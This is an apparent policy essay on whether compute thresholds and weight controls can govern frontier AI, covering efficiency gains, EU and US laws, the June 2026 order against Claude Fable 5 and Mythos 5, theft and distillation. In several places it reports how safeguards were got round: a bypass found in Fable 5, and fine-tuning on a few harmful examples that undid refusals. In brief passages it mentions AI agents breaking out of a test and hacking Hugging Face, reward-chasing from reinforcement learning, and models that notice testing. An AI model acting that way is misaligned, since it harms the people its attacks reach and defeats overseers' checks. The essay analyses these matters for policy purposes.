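*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts *g* at about 6. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The 90-day run in the earlier example, which needed 32,000 chips, would need about 150 after three years.

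An inspector would find it very hard to catch a training run of 4.6 × 10²³ operations. That is only about one and a half times the size of GPT-3's run, and Shavit calculated that catching runs as small as GPT-3's would mean checking about a quarter of all AI chips every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute as time passes, or cover a great deal from the start. It also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. With both cheaper computing and more efficient algorithms, a training run that cost $390 million would cost about $820,000 three years later.

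### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 test results from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They fitted a statistical model that scores AI models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. The shared scale lets them compare AI models that were not tested on the same benchmarks.

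They then assumed that capability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To measure *k*, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They found enough data for three families of LLaMA, a series of models from Meta, and got an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of better methods raised capability about as much as using six times the compute.

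The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from three families of four models each. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

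Older estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave about 3 times a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an early estimate by Hernandez and Brown, who found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, but they were studying image recognition. The choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly gain | Basis | 10²⁶ operations become, after one year | After three years | Time to fall tenfold |
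|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 3 | *International AI Safety Report* | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.0 years |
| 20 | Ho and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 only | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.8 years |

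The formula probably exaggerates how much small developers gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. He gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, the requirement will fall more slowly as it gets smaller, and the three-year figures in the table are too low. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

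However, the rate may be rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason at length before they answer. Companies were also spending more, so faster progress in capability doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in efficiency. Still, planning on the slow rates in the table would be unwise.

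### Claude and the legal thresholds

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave direct evidence that the legal thresholds are out of date. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments.

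The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶, in which case matching it with newer methods that are three times as efficient would still take 10²⁶. Nesov is right that an agreement's prospects depend on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which Anthropic has not published.

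The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models to regulate:

- **European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the line or change the number.
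- **California.** The law known as SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.
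- **New York.** The RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to 机器之心.

Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold in both states. The company may still have duties in California, because anyone who has trained one model above the threshold counts as a "frontier developer". But a rival that has never trained such a model could sell equally capable models and have no duties under SB 53.

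Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Kaplan's disclosure helps that campaign, but it is easier to believe because it also supports regulating more of his own company's products. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold is about 100 times below what the leading models use and would burden smaller developers. Four days later, Kaplan's article showed that the comparison was wrong for most Claude models.

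Sacks's better objection is that a fixed line at 10²⁵ would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as he wrote in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will start to train models that large, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies that pose little danger. Meanwhile, dangerous abilities will become possible below it. Lowering the threshold helps with only the second problem, and not for long. At a sixfold yearly gain, moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for about 15 months of progress.

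### Do the leaders keep their lead?

Better efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model with the same budget. A company with a thousand times as much compute as a small laboratory will still have the better model next year, so the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first. Governments can then require those few companies to test their models and share warnings, which gives everyone else time to prepare before the ability spreads.

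How long a follower takes to match a leader's current model depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader trains with *r* times as much compute, both know the same methods, and better methods make compute *g* times as effective each year. If the follower's compute stays the same, it will catch up after log *r*/log *g* years. With a tenfold compute lead and a sixfold yearly gain, that takes about 15 months. If the follower also triples its compute every year, it takes about 10 months.

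The actual lead over open-weight models is shorter, at most a few months according to Kapoor and Narayanan. If a follower that triples its compute every year is four months behind, the formula implies that the leader has only about 2.6 times as much effective compute. Yet the leading American companies have far more chips than the Chinese companies that publish the best open models. The gap is probably small partly because followers train on the leaders' outputs. Leaders may also have used less compute for each model than outsiders assumed, as Kaplan says Anthropic did. And benchmarks may miss some of what the leaders' models do better.

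The defenders' head start can be somewhat longer than the gap between public models suggests, because companies have better models than the ones they sell. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, which combines many tests. Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by early December, scored 179.4. The stronger model gives outside experts extra time to find and repair the flaws it could exploit, but only if Anthropic lets them test it before release.

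The leading AI companies also spend much more on compute every year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending triples each year. A competitor has to increase its spending just as fast to avoid falling further behind in compute, so the lead is unlikely to disappear while this growth continues.

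Pilz, Heim and Brown are therefore right that someone will usually see a danger coming, but the warning time is now short. There may be enough time to repair software, but not to prepare for a new pathogen.

### What the count leaves out

A count of training operations leaves out the compute used to run the model. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it answers, and a user can have it try a problem many times and keep the best result. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for every weight the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion weights and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, 50 attempts take about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of a training threshold of 10²⁶. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds.

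Having a model make many attempts at a task works best where the user can quickly tell which attempt succeeded. Someone who wants to break into a computer can run each program the model writes and see whether it works. Someone who wants to build a virus would have to test each design in a laboratory, so extra attempts help much less. A rule based on training compute will therefore underestimate a model's danger most in cybersecurity.

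Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different error. The new model benefits from the stronger model's training, but its own operation count doesn't include that training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. The European law counts the operations used to generate training data, but these add little to the total. A model that uses 200 billion weights needs only about 4 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, even if its own training took 10²⁶. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered any model distilled from a regulated one if the computing cost more than $5 million. A developer can avoid such a rule only by hiding where the data came from or by spending less.

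### What could replace the number

If lawmakers mainly want to identify the leading companies, they can use spending instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A large company can't escape this test by training more efficiently, because it will probably spend the savings on more research. But the test would miss a small group with an efficient method, the kind of developer that a falling compute requirement helps most.

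OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, however much compute the training used, so the measure accounts for better training methods. A company can check it before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan replied that loss doesn't measure anything the model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies could also deliberately make their loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, since no customer pays for a low loss.

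Kaplan added that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he cites automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which those with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls this preliminary, and the best-behaved model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which is one reason for caution.

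Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including whether it can escape monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the company would check the results. This approach is closer to what governments worry about than any count of operations, but it takes much more judgement. The evaluation group METR has also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Testing also has to wait until at least part of the model exists, whereas a developer can know its training compute in advance.

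Compute could still be a useful measure if regulators counted all of a company's computing instead of one run at a time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Governments or the companies themselves could then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though this is speculative. Counting all compute would catch a company that progressed through thousands of small experiments without ever training a model above the legal threshold, but it would miss a developer that the auditors didn't know about.

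Laws can also require incidents to be reported whatever the size of the model, but which incidents count depends on the wording here too. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

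California now has an opportunity to change both rules. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, as Morrison Foerster notes. But legislators would have to pass each new threshold the department recommends, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by more than 80% between reviews.

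## Can model weights be held back? Release, theft and remote access

Once a model exists, a limit on training compute no longer restricts it. Control then depends on who has the weights, and weights are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 27 minutes.

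Running the model is harder, because the chips have to hold the weights in fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the full file needs at least 25 of them, or four servers of eight chips. Users often shrink such a file by storing each weight less precisely, which normally reduces the model's ability only slightly. At half a byte per weight, the file takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in one server. At the 2024 rental price used earlier, that server would cost about $45 an hour.

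| Weights in the model | File size at two bytes each | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | Size at half a byte each | What can hold the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 gigabytes | 43 seconds | 13.5 gigabytes | A good laptop |
| 120 billion | 240 gigabytes | About 3 minutes | 60 gigabytes | One H100 |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | About 27 minutes | 500 gigabytes | A server with eight H100s |

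Small models need no special equipment. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop. A government that controls chips can therefore limit how many copies of a leaked trillion-weight model people run, but it can do almost nothing to stop them running a small one.

### Open release

Nobody can take back published weights. The developer can delete the file from its own site, and a court can order other sites to do the same, but neither step removes copies on private drives. The developer also can't see what people ask the model to do, or close the account of someone who misuses it. A cloud company that runs an open model for its customers can still refuse some requests, but a customer can avoid those refusals by renting chips and running the model themselves.

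Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best private ones, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a private model is likely to become public soon afterwards, unless companies stop publishing weights, either by choice or because a government makes them.

Safeguards don't reliably survive release. A company that serves its own model usually runs separate filters on requests and answers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without those filters. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but further training can undo that. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many requests it had previously refused. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the company could tighten its checks afterwards, which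 the publisher of an open model can't do.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place works better. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and a group with more data and computing power might train the missing knowledge into them. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because repairing a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one.

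### Theft

A company that never publishes its weights can still lose them. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made a voluntary promise to the White House to protect unreleased weights from hackers and from their own staff. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security.

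Anthropic adopted stricter rules in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It announced more than 100 security measures, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. RAND had recommended limits of this kind a year earlier. Anthropic designed the rules to stop criminals and most corporate spies, and said they were not meant to stop a state that targeted the company specifically. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended especially strong security for models that could speed up AI research.

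The companies evidently think their security still needs work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security.

The best-known leaks came from people who already had permission to use the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Both cases support RAND's advice to limit the number of people with access.

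Outsiders and employees have also stolen other secrets. In 2023 a hacker read messages on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems that held the company's models, according to the *New York Times*. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. These cases are little guide to how often states steal weights, because a state could run a stolen model in secret.

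### Distillation

A rival can also distil a model without obtaining its weights, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The new model can gain many of the stronger one's skills, though it is not a copy.

A fairly small number of answers from one model can be enough to improve another. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its reasoning model R1, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek had used, but an average of only about 670 per account, which an ordinary customer might easily reach. A limit on each account would not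 stop such a campaign, so the company has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not a crime in itself, and developers commonly use it on their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing products.

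People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several. The second view is easier to believe. Sixteen million answers can teach a model a good deal about how to reason or write code, but DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it also had to design the model and keep thousands of chips running. The first view suits a government that wants to show its chip controls would otherwise have worked. Settling the question would require examining the Chinese companies' training data, which they don't publish.

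### The licence rule of January 2025

The United States first tried to control exports of weights in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered unpublished models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse one. The rule's exemption for close allies also applied to weights. The rule covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. In it, officials also warned cloud companies to ask foreign customers who trained very large models whether they planned to export the weights.

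Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to do so, according to GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, but the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule "has never been enforced". Its entry for model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

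The control would probably have achieved little against any of the three ways of losing a model. It exempted developers who publish their weights, and thieves would have ignored its licence requirement. It would not have covered distillation, because a company that distils a model never receives the weights. The rule would mainly have affected where American companies could store copies to serve foreign customers. Its threshold would also have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

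### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government tried to control the use of a model instead of its weights. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing flaws in software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

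On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

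The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify a few software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

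Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found all the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model tested could also write the same attack code, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could check it because those models were already in use. If it is right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone. The test doesn't show that Kimi had caught up with Mythos 5 in general, since a task that Haiku can do is a poor way to compare the best models.

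A harder test also found a small gap between leading models. Britain's AI Security Institute had each model attempt a multi-step simulated cyberattack ten times. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and an early version of Mythos three times, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. With only ten tries each, two equally good models would differ by at least one success about 80% of the time. Transformer argued that the order could provide "friction and time" but could not contain an ability already appearing elsewhere, noting that two Chinese companies had released strong open-weight models at about the time of the ban.

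On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from its order. It withdrew the order on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how to release future models, and report malicious use, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to impose the order again. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but wrongly refuses ordinary programming requests more often than before.

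### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials regularly send such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world.

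Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter relied on. One lets the department impose temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign spies might want a model that is good at hacking, but says nobody had ever used the second power to require a licence for users in every country.

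Both powers apply only if something has been exported. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the government needed to show that Anthropic had given its users the technology, but not that anything had crossed a border.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest thing to control under this law, because they are the technology itself. But when people use a model over a network, its weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who could fix the problem. The government might also have argued that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, were controlled technology, but the letter named the two models, not particular answers.

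The remaining argument was that using a model is itself an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security had long held that letting foreigners use software they could not download was not an export. Mayer Brown also points to Representative Lawler's bill on remote access, which Congress would hardly need if the bureau could already control such access.

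The government could have replied that distillation makes access almost as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the same rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from that code to something like the source code. Distillation is also slow and imperfect, so it is hard to see why it should count for more.

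Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court decided the matter, so the government can try the same thing again. But in November the bureau avoided the problem for rented chips by requiring a licence for the chips instead of the rental.

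### What a company can take back

The June order had an immediate effect because Anthropic still had the only known copies of the weights. If it had published them on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late to hold them back.

A company that serves its own model also has milder options than shutting it down. It can add a filter, as Anthropic did, or send a suspicious request to a weaker model. It can keep records and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Most of these measures affect some innocent users too. Customers lose some privacy, and a strict filter also refuses people trying to protect their own systems.

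Shutting down the model affects everyone who uses it. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the June order was interfering with legitimate defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A narrower order was possible in principle, but only if Anthropic already knew who its customers were. Checking everyone's nationality in advance would have made the shutdown smaller, but it would have required collecting identity documents from a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong.

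Agreed standards could also prevent an unnecessary shutdown. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find the method. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first point. The company that sells the model should not assign the scores alone, but a government that used such a scale would at least have to explain why it acted.

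The order also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American services. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American government's power a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed AI of its own. European companies can already download open weights, which no foreign government can turn off. Each such order is therefore likely to push some customers towards models that nobody can supervise or withdraw.

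### China's draft export list

China's government has proposed almost the reverse of the June order. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy on computers abroad any model that contains restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use the same models through websites, apps and other online services. This would let Chinese companies earn money abroad while keeping the weights in China, but it would not prevent foreigners from distilling the models.

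The draft leaves out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Controlling it would be pointless because anyone can copy it. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, before the rules were final. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

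Registration within six days suggests that officials did not intend to block ordinary releases. But the process gives them a chance to stop a dangerous model before anyone has downloaded it, which the American rule of 2025 deliberately did not provide for open models. The commerce ministry says one purpose of registration is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and change malicious software by themselves.

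The Chinese government may go further. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the Chinese and US governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. Chinese companies publish the strongest ones, so if Beijing refused to allow their release, it could keep more powerful weights out of circulation than any rule the United States has tried. The rest of the world would then also be relying on China's judgement about which models are dangerous.

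### Delay, coverage, evasion and burden

Keeping weights private gains time only until somebody publishes an equally good model, which now takes a few months for general-purpose models. The June order lasted 18 days and probably gained no time against the bypass that prompted it, because other models could already do the same things. A control could gain more time where only a few developers are working on an ability, as with some specialised biology models. It could also gain more time if China stopped its companies from publishing models, but nobody knows how quickly developers elsewhere would take those companies' place.

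None of the legal controls has covered more than a small part of the problem. The 2025 rule left out open weights and never took effect in practice. The June order covered two models from one company. The Chinese draft would cover only new releases from China. Company security does more to prevent leaks than any of these controls because it covers the most advanced private models, but it depends largely on what each company chooses to spend.

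How hard it is to get around a control depends heavily on how the model leaves the company. Stealing well-guarded weights takes a capable spy agency or a dishonest insider. Distillation takes thousands of accounts, a lot of money and a developer who can already train a strong model. Downloading a published file takes a few minutes and no skill, though running a very large model for many people still takes many chips.

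Keeping model weights private places little burden on customers who never needed the file, but the burden is much heavier when a government cuts off a service people already depend on or a model they have built products around. *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Tang, 2026), published by an official Chinese newspaper, reports that the Little Tech Association asked the US government in August 2026 not to block access to these models. The association represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups, which want the models because they cost far less than American companies' private ones. A ban would raise those startups' costs at once, while anyone planning a crime could keep using a copy downloaded earlier.
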